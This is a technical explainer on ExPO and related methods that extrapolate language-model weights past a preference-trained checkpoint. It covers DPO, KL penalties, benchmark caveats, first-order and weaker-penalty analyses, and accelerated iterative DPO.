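# Extrapolating model weights beyond an aligned checkpoint: ExPO and related methods

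## Preference training, checkpoints and the benchmarks used to score them

Model extrapolation changes a language model by arithmetic on its weights, without further training. It takes two saved copies of the model, one from before and one from after training to fit human preferences, and continues the straight line from the first copy's weights past the second's. The best-known version is ExPO, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) and published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025.

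In one ExPO experiment, researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model a fifth of the usual steps of direct preference optimization (DPO, a common method of preference training), then multiplied the resulting change in its weights by 3.5. The extrapolated model scored 21.3% on a standard benchmark, compared with 17.3% for the fully trained model. This is surprising because the full run uses five times as many preference judgements, so one would expect it to produce the better model. Explaining the result requires looking at what preference training does to the weights, and how much the higher score means depends on the benchmark.

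### From pretraining to the aligned checkpoint

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter model has about seven billion weights, arranged in a few hundred tables called tensors, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce some measure of error. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment of training. Two checkpoints of the same model have the same layout, so one can subtract the first from the second, weight by weight. Each checkpoint can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the difference as the arrow from the first point to the second.

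Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, after which it is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, producing the SFT checkpoint, with weights θ0. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) document this process well in *Zephyr*, and later work on extrapolation relies heavily on their recipe. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with open weights, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they skipped SFT and went straight to preference training, the model learned nothing useful from the preferences.

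A model that imitates example answers gets no information about which of two passable answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies it. The standard pipeline comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. Contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same training lowered scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, a loss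 the team called an "alignment tax".

A reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers, so only the differences between its scores are meaningful. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the rankings people gave as probable as possible.

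The reinforcement learning does not simply maximise this score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective, in slightly different notation, as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the model generates, r(x, y) the reward model's score, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that the model with weights θ gives that answer. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. The second term is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over answers the current model generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two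 models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is large, a small gain in score can offset only a small departure from the SFT checkpoint. As β approaches zero, the objective depends only on the score.

Rafailov's team give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model was trained on answers close to those of the SFT checkpoint, so its scores are unreliable for answers far from them. Second, the penalty keeps the model's answers varied, whereas maximizing the score alone tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers. Both reasons favor staying near the SFT checkpoint, but neither determines the right value of β, so ordinary preference training may stop short of where it should.

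DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov et al. solved this equation for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the new probability over the reference probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A language model and its reference together define an implicit reward model, and DPO can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small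 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

The DPO loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. β still controls the strength of that constraint.

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr on preference pairs built from UltraFeedback, a collection of some 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They used the top-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Much of this literature therefore relies on GPT-4's preferences rather than human ones. This stage produces the aligned checkpoint, with weights θ1. The model is aligned only in a narrow sense, because Tunstall's group trained it for helpfulness and state that they did not consider safety, for instance whether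 it gives harmful answers.

Publishers of open models use "base" for the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning. In work on preference training, it often means the starting point of that stage, as in Rafailov's "base reference policy", which is the SFT checkpoint. Descriptions of extrapolation as moving away from "the base" normally mean the SFT checkpoint too, though Zheng's team also use "Base" for a pretrained model in one experiment. Confusing the two would change the method considerably. The weight change from the SFT checkpoint to the aligned checkpoint isolates the preference training. The change from the pretrained model also includes everything that SFT did, so extending it would exaggerate the imitation of example answers along with the learned preferences.

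### How far preference training moves the weights

Zheng and colleagues, whose controlled experiments use the public zephyr-7b-dpo as the fully trained model, assume that preference training moves the weights only a short way because the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The training settings probably matter at least as much. Tunstall's team used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, which is forty times lower. They used AdamW in both stages, and with that optimiser the learning rate largely determines how far a weight can move in one step. The DPO run is also short, since Zheng's team trained for a single pass over 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, or fewer than 500 steps. They also set β to 0.01, a tenth of the value in the original Zephyr recipe, so the penalty was light. If the weights did stay close to the SFT checkpoint, that would therefore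 not prove that the penalty kept them there.

A small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Those few hundred training steps took the model from 8.7% to 17.3% on the benchmark where the extrapolated model later reached 21.3%. The KL penalty acts on output probabilities and doesn't directly limit the weights. Two models can also have very different weights and produce similar text. Extrapolation uses only the weights.

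### Interpolation and mode connectivity

Interpolation means taking weights on the straight line between two checkpoints, for example the average of the two. A network's output depends on its weights in a very non-linear way, so there is no obvious reason for interpolation to give a working model, and it usually fails for networks that start from different random weights. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers separately and found that for one type, the error rose to 90% at the middle of the line, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Yet they could join the same two networks by a curved or once-bent path along which accuracy hardly changed, a property called "mode connectivity". Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery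 Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when error also stays low along the straight line. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. If the copies had shared enough early training, the error along the line between them barely rose above the error at its ends. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for a small image classifier, and 20% was enough for a larger one.

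An SFT checkpoint and the aligned checkpoint made from it share all of pretraining and SFT and probably lie close together, so one would expect performance to change smoothly along the line between them. The analogy with the experiments of Frankle and colleagues is loose, because those concern image classifiers and compare two networks trained from the same starting point, whereas extrapolation uses a checkpoint and another trained from it. But Zheng and colleagues tested the line directly by interpolating between SFT checkpoints and the DPO or RLHF checkpoints trained from them. They scored the answers with a separate reward model and found that the blends usually scored somewhere between the two ends. This gave them the idea for ExPO. If a blend of a weak and a strong model lands in between, perhaps the aligned checkpoint is itself such a blend, with a better model further along the line.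 Mode connectivity doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only the line between two checkpoints, and extrapolation goes past the aligned one.

### AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench

The percentages above come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which consists of 805 instructions of the kind people type into a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, comparing the two answers and returning the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. A score of 50% would mean a tie with GPT-4 Turbo, so 17.3% and 21.3% are both clear losses, as expected for small open models of that period.

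The judge favors long answers, so a model can easily inflate its raw win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the identity of the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate to estimate how the judge would have chosen had the answers been equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%, so a model can still gain a little by writing more.

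Dubois and colleagues also compared the resulting ranking of models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. Those models differ widely in ability, whereas research on extrapolation compares close variants of a single model, often only a few points apart. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the judge orders such variants as people would. Differences of a few points can also be due to chance. If every comparison were a plain win or loss, a win rate near 20% on 805 instructions would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

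*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. The team was led by Lianmin Zheng, not the Chujie Zheng of ExPO. Each question has a follow-up, which the model answers in a second turn. In the version relevant to ExPO, GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rival answer, and the model's score is the average. The team found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. When they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists, GPT-4 was misled by the padding in only 8.7% of cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-3.5. But with the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions as correct in 14 of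 20 trials. The team also warned that marking answers one at a time can miss subtle differences. MT-Bench has no correction for length.

The two benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and both depend on GPT-4 models that later systems have far surpassed. For Zephyr-style models, GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels used in training. A higher score shows that the model has moved further towards responses that GPT-4 rates highly. It shows that people would prefer the model's responses only to the extent that GPT-4's ratings match human preferences.

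## The extrapolation rule and the first-order argument for it

Extrapolation adds a further multiple of the weight difference to the aligned checkpoint:

$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha\,\Delta\theta,\qquad \Delta\theta=\theta_1-\theta_0$$

Here θ2 is the weights of the extrapolated model and α is the extrapolation strength, which is the same for every weight. Suppose a weight is 0.2000 in the SFT checkpoint and 0.2002 in the aligned checkpoint, a difference of 0.0002. With α = 0.5 the rule gives 0.2002 + 0.0001 = 0.2003, and with α = 2.5 it gives 0.2002 + 0.0005 = 0.2007. If preference training lowered a weight, extrapolation lowers it further, and if training didn't change a weight, neither does extrapolation.

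The rule can also be written as θ2 = θ0 + (1 + α)Δθ. The α of 2.5 that produced the 21.3% score on AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore multiplies the whole change made by preference training by 3.5. Values of α between −1 and 0 give interpolation. Some papers report the total multiple, 1 + α, instead of α. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, calls this multiple β, which is also the usual symbol for the weight of the KL penalty. A β of 1.5 in that paper is an α of 0.5 here.

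### The procedure

In practice the method is a short search over values of α:

1. Take an SFT checkpoint and the aligned checkpoint trained from it.
2. Subtract the first from the second, tensor by tensor, to get Δθ.
3. Pick a value of α, add αΔθ to the aligned checkpoint and save the result as a new model.
4. Generate the new model's answers to a set of development prompts and average the scores that a reward model gives them.
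5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of α, including α = 0, and keep the best.
6. Test the chosen model on a benchmark that had no part in the choice.

For step 4, Zheng and colleagues used the development split of UltraFeedback, which has about 1,000 prompts. Their reward model had not been used to label the preference data or to train any of the models they tested. This lowers the risk that a model scores well because of quirks it learned from the same reward model.

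Steps 2 and 3 take a few lines of code and no gradients. The extrapolated model has the same size and layout as the aligned one, so it takes no more compute to run, and the team compare tuning α to tuning a sampling temperature. Step 1 can be harder. When the team chose their models in 2024, the publishers of Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen had released aligned models without the SFT checkpoints behind them, so no one outside those companies could use the method on those models.

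### Versions of the paper, and other methods called EXPO

The argument for the rule changed between versions of the paper. The first version, posted on 25 April 2024, was titled *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. The "weak" models are the two known checkpoints, and the "strong" one is the extrapolated model. This version aimed to get a stronger model from a moderately trained one with little computation. The team revised the paper in May and presented it that summer at a workshop on human feedback at ICML, a machine learning conference. After three more revisions between April and May 2025, it was published as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 abstract opens with the computation that preference training requires and presents extrapolation as a way to do less of that training.

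Several unrelated methods have the same name, with varying capitals. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) is the easiest to confuse with this one, because it also concerns preference training and uses the term "interpolation" in its results. However, it is a training loss, and it interpolates between the reference model's output probabilities and the ideal ones, not between two sets of weights. The other three are reinforcement learning methods. *ExPO* (2025) trains a reasoning model on its own explanations, *EXPO* (2025) pairs a large policy with a small one that edits its actions, and *EXPO* (2026) adapts the KL penalty during training to encourage exploration.

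### The aligned checkpoint as a blend

In the April 2024 version, Zheng and colleagues start from an assumption about where the aligned checkpoint lies. They suppose that some better-aligned model exists, with weights θ*, and that the aligned checkpoint is a blend of it and the SFT checkpoint:

$$\theta_1=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta^*,\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1$$

Solving for θ* gives the extrapolation rule, with α = 1/λ − 1. If preference training covered two thirds of the distance to the better model, then λ = 2/3 and α = 0.5 reaches that model. If training covered a fifth of the distance, the right α is 4. When λ = 1, the aligned checkpoint is already the better model and α is 0.

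For any α, there is a point θ* that satisfies the equation, since the equation only describes a point further along the line. The algebra therefore gives no evidence that this point is a better model, which has to be assumed. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which proposes a related method, objects that the assumption "lacks theoretical support".

In the ExPO interpolation test, blends of an SFT checkpoint and the model trained from it usually scored between the two. The scores came from one reward model on the UltraFeedback development prompts, though earlier work on blending models had found the same pattern. The test rules out the possibility that the line between the checkpoints passes through broken models, which would have made the method fail immediately. But the test covers only blends between the checkpoints, and the method needs a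 better model outside that range.

The same version names two conditions for success. The aligned checkpoint must not yet be trained to its optimum, and Δθ must be of "high quality", meaning that moving along it improves alignment. For the first condition, the team note that developers keep improving the alignment of GPT-4 and Claude. This shows that better models are possible, but not that extrapolating along Δθ would reach one. For the second, they point out that preference training starts at the SFT checkpoint and aims to increase a preference signal, so the net change should point towards more of it. They describe extrapolation as a "global gradient update", a single large step in the direction of all the training steps combined. Ordinary training recomputes the direction after each small step, whereas extrapolation keeps the same direction throughout.

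### Two first-order expansions

Later texts put the argument in terms of calculus. Write J(θ) for how well aligned the model with weights θ is, on whatever measure preference training improves. A first-order expansion replaces J near a chosen point by a straight line with the same slope, which is accurate for small enough steps. Zheng and colleagues were already appealing to such an approximation in the abstract for the 2024 workshop. The 2024 argument expands J around the aligned checkpoint:

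$$J(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\;\approx\;J(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla J(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The term ∇J(θ1)·Δθ is the slope of J at the aligned checkpoint, measured along the line. If it is positive, a small enough α will increase J. If it is zero or negative, the approximation offers no reason to extrapolate. The sign is awkward to check, because J can be higher at θ1 than at θ0 and still be flat or falling at θ1.

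The 2025 argument avoids this difficulty by expanding around the SFT checkpoint. It relies on the premise that preference training changes the weights only slightly, so that a straight line is a fair description of J over the whole distance from θ0 to θ1:

$$J(\theta_1)\;\approx\;J(\theta_0)+\nabla J(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Preference training improved the model, so J(θ1) is larger than J(θ0) and the slope term must be positive. Now apply the same straight line to the extrapolated model, which lies 1 + α times as far from the SFT checkpoint:

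$$J(\theta_2)\;\approx\;J(\theta_0)+(1+\alpha)\,\nabla J(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta\;\approx\;J(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\big[J(\theta_1)-J(\theta_0)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the improvement from preference training, so the 2025 version derives the gain from a measurable quantity instead of an unknown slope. But it must assume that J is nearly linear over the entire path from the SFT checkpoint to the extrapolated model, which is a much stronger assumption than the 2024 expansion's near-linearity over the extra step alone. With α = 2.5, the full path is 3.5 times as long as the one from the SFT checkpoint to the aligned checkpoint.

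We can check the last formula against Zheng and colleagues' own results. On the AlpacaEval instructions, the SFT checkpoint had an average reward of 3.42 and the model trained on a fifth of the data had 4.70, an improvement of 1.28. If J were linear, extrapolating with α = 2.5 would add 2.5 × 1.28 = 3.20 and bring the reward to 7.90. Zheng and colleagues measured 6.95. The direction was therefore right, and the gain was roughly 70% of the prediction, which is respectable for such a long step, but J was clearly no longer linear. J has to curve somewhere, because otherwise a larger α would always be better and the search in step 5 would never end. The first-order argument can show at most that some extrapolation helps, not how much to use.

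### Two curves that both rise to the aligned checkpoint

A small example shows how much the effect of extrapolation depends on the curvature of the score. Let γ be the position on the line, with γ = 0 at the SFT checkpoint and γ = 1 at the aligned one, so the extrapolated model is at γ = 1 + α. If the score is 3γ − γ², it is still rising at the aligned checkpoint, so we call this curve "unfinished". On a "finished" curve, 2γ − γ², training stopped exactly at the peak.

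| Position γ | Strength α | Unfinished: 3γ − γ² | Finished: 2γ − γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT checkpoint) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 (aligned checkpoint) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

On the unfinished curve, the peak is at γ = 1.5. An α of 0.5 raises the score from 2 to 2.25, α = 1 brings it back to 2, and α = 2 erases the whole gain from preference training. For any curve of this quadratic shape that is still rising at the aligned checkpoint, the break-even point is at twice the best α. Someone who has found a good α therefore has only a little room to overshoot.

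On the finished curve, every positive α lowers the score. Between positions 0 and 1, however, the score rises throughout in both cases and blends score between their endpoints, so the interpolation test cannot distinguish the two. The signs in the premises of the 2025 argument do not distinguish them either. On the finished curve, the slope at the SFT checkpoint is positive, at 2, and the aligned checkpoint beats the SFT checkpoint by 1. The formula then predicts a score of 1.5 at α = 0.5, where the true score is 0.75. The 2024 expansion correctly predicts no gain, because the slope at γ = 1 is zero.

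If the curve between the checkpoints is quadratic, its shape shows whether it is still climbing at γ = 1. It is still climbing if it has made less than 75% of its total gain by the midpoint. The finished curve has made exactly 75% by then, and the unfinished one only 62.5%. The rule doesn't hold for curves in general, and neural networks provide simple counterexamples.

### What other networks suggest about the shape

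The practice of scoring a network along a straight line in weight space goes back to Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe's *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014). They computed the training loss along the line from a network's random initial weights to its trained ones, for seven kinds of model, and for most of them the loss fell smoothly. They remarked that a single coarse search along the line could train a network well if the right direction were known in advance. The search over α is a search of this kind, in the direction given by preference training. But the only low point they found on a line from a random position to a trained network was the trained network itself, so going past it would have increased the loss.

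Their smallest example shows why. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, y = w₁w₂x, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1. If both weights start near 0 and end at 1, then at position γ each equals γ, the output is γ², and the squared error is (1 − γ²)². The error is 1 at the start, about 0.56 halfway and 0 at the end, but at γ = 1.5 it is about 1.56, which is worse than before training. The midpoint has only 44% of the gain, so by the three-quarters rule there should be plenty of room for extrapolation, but there is none. The rule can be even more misleading for larger networks. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) repeated the experiment at a more modern scale and found that the loss stays high until close to the trained weights, so a score can rise steeply just before it peaks.

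This curvature can matter even if preference training moves the weights very little. If training has reached the best point nearby, the slope there is zero and only the curvature remains, so a short move does not make a first-order argument safe. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) analyzes nearly this case. It considers a network that reaches a minimum of its loss close to where it started, and expands the loss to second order around that minimum. Along the line, the remaining loss is then proportional to (1 − γ)², and the improvement to 1 − (1 − γ)² = 2γ − γ², which is the finished curve again.

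Lucas and colleagues found that networks whose weights moved further in training were significantly more likely to show bumps in the loss along the line. The loss fell steadily and reliably for networks trained with plain gradient descent, but often did not for those trained with Adam, a close relative of the optimizer used for Zephyr. A short preference-training run should make bumps less likely because the weights move little, though the optimizer may make them more likely.

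These experiments mostly trained models from random weights to convergence and measured the training loss. A preference-training run starts from a capable model and lasts a few hundred steps, and a developer may well stop it before the score has peaked, especially if the run is cut short. Suppose training moves in a straight line towards the weights where the score peaks and stops a fifth of the way there. The best α is then 4, as the blend formula gave for λ = 1/5. This is the best case for the method, and it explains why a partly trained model should gain more from extrapolation than a fully trained one. Real training does not follow a straight line, so the peak along Δθ will normally be nearer and lower than in this example.

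Experiments beyond the endpoints have found both kinds of behavior. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* reports scores that rise and then fall as the extrapolation lengthens, like the unfinished curve. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) studies two models that generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars, one tuned for realistic traffic and the other for dangerous traffic. Along the line through the two models' weights, the preference reward dropped sharply as soon as the weights went past either model. Neither model was trained from the other, so the line did not continue a single training run, and the result does not count directly against ExPO. But it shows that blends of two models can work well right up to both ends of the line and fail just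 past them.

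## Extrapolation as a weaker penalty and as momentum

The first-order argument is approximate because nobody knows how the score depends on the weights. For output probabilities, an exact result holds if preference training reaches the optimum of its objective. Extrapolating the log-probabilities of the model's answers by α then gives the model that training would have produced with a weaker KL penalty, β/(1 + α) instead of β.

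### The optimum under a weaker penalty

Write π0(y | x) for the probability that the SFT checkpoint gives answer y to prompt x, and π1(y | x) for the aligned checkpoint's probability. The closed-form optimum on which DPO relies is then

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities. Training therefore changes each answer's log-probability by r/β, up to a constant for each prompt. Now apply the extrapolation rule to the log-probabilities instead of the weights:

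$$\log\pi_2=\log\pi_1+\alpha\,(\log\pi_1-\log\pi_0)+\text{const}=\log\pi_0+\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r}{\beta}+\text{const}$$

This is the same closed form with β/(1 + α) in place of β. For β = 0.01 and α = 2.5, the new penalty is 0.01/3.5, or about 0.0029.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 0.0069 and 0.0139. At β = 0.01 the factors exp(r/β) are then 1, 2 and 4.

| Answer | Reward | SFT checkpoint | Aligned, β = 0.01 | α = 1 (β = 0.005) | α = 2.5 (β ≈ 0.0029) |
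|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 37.5% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| B | 0.0069 | 30% | 37.5% | 35.3% | 20.2% |
| C | 0.0139 | 10% | 25% | 47.1% | 76.2% |

The last two columns can be computed from the two before them without knowing the rewards. Training multiplied C's probability by 2.5, so α = 1 multiplies it by 2.5 again, and rescaling the three results to sum to 100% gives C 47.1%.

The average reward keeps rising as α increases, because its rate of increase is the variance of the reward divided by β, which is never negative. But this holds only for the reward used in training. If the reward model is wrong about C, extrapolation raises the probability of a bad answer from 25% to 76%, and a human judge would see the model get worse. Under the identity, whether to extrapolate depends on whether β was too large, which the identity can't determine.

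It also assumes that training reached the optimum, which isn't true of a run cut short. Suppose a model stopped after a fifth of its training matches the optimum for a penalty of 0.035. Extrapolating with α = 2.5 then gives the optimum for 0.01, which may be the penalty its developer chose. In that case, extrapolation makes up for the missing training and doesn't weaken the chosen penalty. A higher benchmark score after extrapolation could have either explanation.

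### Decoding-time realignment

Liu, Guo and colleagues derived the same identity in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), two months before the first ExPO paper. They write λ for 1 + α. They wanted to let developers try different values of β without training a separate model for each.

The exact formula requires a sum over all possible answers, which is not feasible for text, so the team apply it one token at a time. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. At each step, the method runs both models on the text so far and samples the next token from

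$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,h_1-\alpha\,h_0\big]$$

where h1 and h0 are the logits of the aligned model and the SFT checkpoint. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. The result is also only an approximation to the weaker-penalty optimum. The exact formula gives extra weight to a token that opens up high-reward continuations, and the token-by-token version drops that factor. The factor is 1 for every token at α = 0, but in general not beyond it.

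Liu and colleagues checked the approximation against retraining. They trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts by reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, then compared mixtures approximating penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01 with models retrained at those penalties. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixtures and the retrained models agreed well, even at large α. Some penalties below 0.1 gave better summaries than 0.1 did, so the original penalty was too strong. The agreement was worse on a second measure, how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary that people had preferred, and the gap widened as α grew.

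The team repeated the summarisation experiment with DPO, again at β = 0.1, and this time a stronger penalty was better. So the same nominal β can be too strong for one training method and too weak for another, even on the same task.

They also tested the public version of Zephyr, which was trained with β = 0.1, and scored mixtures from α = −1 to α = 1 on MT-Bench. The score was already near its maximum at α = 0. This test is the closest of theirs to the ExPO experiments, and it gives no reason to extrapolate, though MT-Bench may be too coarse to detect a small gain.

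Large values of α degraded the generated text. At α = 9, Zephyr's warning against credit-card fraud began to run words together. A PaLM 2 model trained to turn lists of arguments into prose without inventing anything did this well at α = 1, but at α = 4 it copied the arguments verbatim and added stray characters. The reward for not inventing anything presumably kept rising, since copying is the safest way to avoid invention.

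### When extrapolating the weights gives the same result

ExPO extrapolates weights, so the identity applies to it only if a straight line in the weights is also a straight line in the log-probabilities. This is true of a softmax-linear policy, a model in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum θ·φ(x, y) of fixed features φ. Inserting θ2 = θ1 + αΔθ gives

$$\theta_2\cdot\varphi=\theta_1\cdot\varphi+\alpha\,(\theta_1\cdot\varphi-\theta_0\cdot\varphi)$$

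which is the rule for log-probabilities, apart from a constant for each prompt. For such a model, ExPO would give exactly the optimum for β/(1 + α).

In a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, the features depend on the weights too, and weights in successive layers multiply one another. Suppose a logit is the product of two weights, and training moves both from 1 to 1.1. The logit then goes from 1 to 1.21. With α = 2.5, extrapolating the weights takes each to 1.35 and the logit to 1.82, which is still close to the 1.74 from extrapolating the logit directly. If training had moved both weights from 1 to 2, the results would be 20.25 and 11.5. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) describes logit extrapolation as a first-order approximation to weight extrapolation and notes that the two coincide only when the logits are linear in the weights. The small weight changes of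 preference training therefore also keep ExPO near the weaker-penalty model.

There is little direct evidence of how closely combining weights approximates combining logits. When Liu's team combined Zephyr's weights instead of its logits, the method still worked, but with some loss of quality on MT-Bench. Li, Yavuz and Joty point out that weight extrapolation has an advantage, because a single model's predictions at different positions in the text are consistent with one another, which mixing logits token by token doesn't ensure.

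### Iterative DPO with Nesterov's momentum

Momentum in optimisation means carrying each step further in the direction of recent movement. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, by Jiafan He, Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu, applies it to iterative DPO and calls the result APO. In iterative DPO, the current model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on these pairs. The next round uses the new model as the reference, so it penalises movement away from that model rather than the original one. He, Yuan and Gu observe that this resembles a proximal point method, a classical scheme in which each step optimises an objective plus a penalty on the distance from the previous point.

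If the reward stayed the same and every round reached its optimum, each round would multiply the probabilities by a factor of exp(r/β). Two rounds would give exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/2 measured from the original model. Under these ideal conditions, extrapolating with α = 1 after one round gives the same result without further training. But a real second round also provides new answers and new judgements of them, which extrapolation cannot.

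APO adds an extrapolation between rounds, following a method that Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983. Starting from π_t, one round works as follows:

1. Generate answers with π_t, have the reward model rank them, and train with DPO, using π_t as the reference. Call the trained model π̂_{t+1}.
2. Extrapolate from the previous trained model through the new one: log π_{t+1} = log π̂_{t+1} + α(log π̂_{t+1} − log π̂_t), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.
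3. Start the next round from the extrapolated model π_{t+1}.

After the last round, APO skips step 2 and outputs the trained model.

The extra steps accumulate across rounds. With α = 0.3 and the same reward r in every round, the model after three rounds is π0 multiplied by exp(3.69r/β), because the first round's reward counts 1.39 times, the second's 1.3 times and the third's once. Plain iterative DPO would multiply π0 by exp(3r/β).

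He, Yuan and Gu prove a bound on how far the final model's average reward falls short of the best possible. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model can represent each round's optimum. With T rounds and N preference pairs in each, and with C standing for terms that depend on the number of rounds and on how well the sampled answers cover the good ones, the bound has the form

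$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\beta}{T}\right)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C}{N\,\beta^2\,(1-\alpha)^2}}\right)$$

The first term is the optimisation error that remains because training stops after T rounds. The second is the statistical error from estimating preferences from a finite sample. Raising α from 0 to 0.3 cuts the first term by 30% and raises the second by 43%. At α = 0.9, the first falls to a tenth of its original size and the second grows tenfold. A large α helps when there is plenty of data, but with little data it mostly amplifies mistakes about what people prefer.

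Both terms depend on α only through the product (1 − α)β. Apart from possible changes in C, plain iterative DPO with a penalty of (1 − α)β would have the same bound. The analysis therefore does not show that momentum has any advantage over a weaker penalty. APO reduces the error by a constant factor, whereas classical Nesterov acceleration improves the error from order 1/T to order 1/T² on smooth convex problems.

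The experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model. The team took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, divided them among three rounds, sampled five answers to each prompt and let PairRM, a small reward model, choose the best and worst. They set α to 0.3. Although the theory concerns probabilities, they extrapolated the weights, with the softmax-linear case as justification. The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

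| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
| DPO, round 1 (shared by both methods) | 25.35% | 30.71% | 2,369 |
| The same model, extrapolated | 28.23% | 35.75% | 2,640 |
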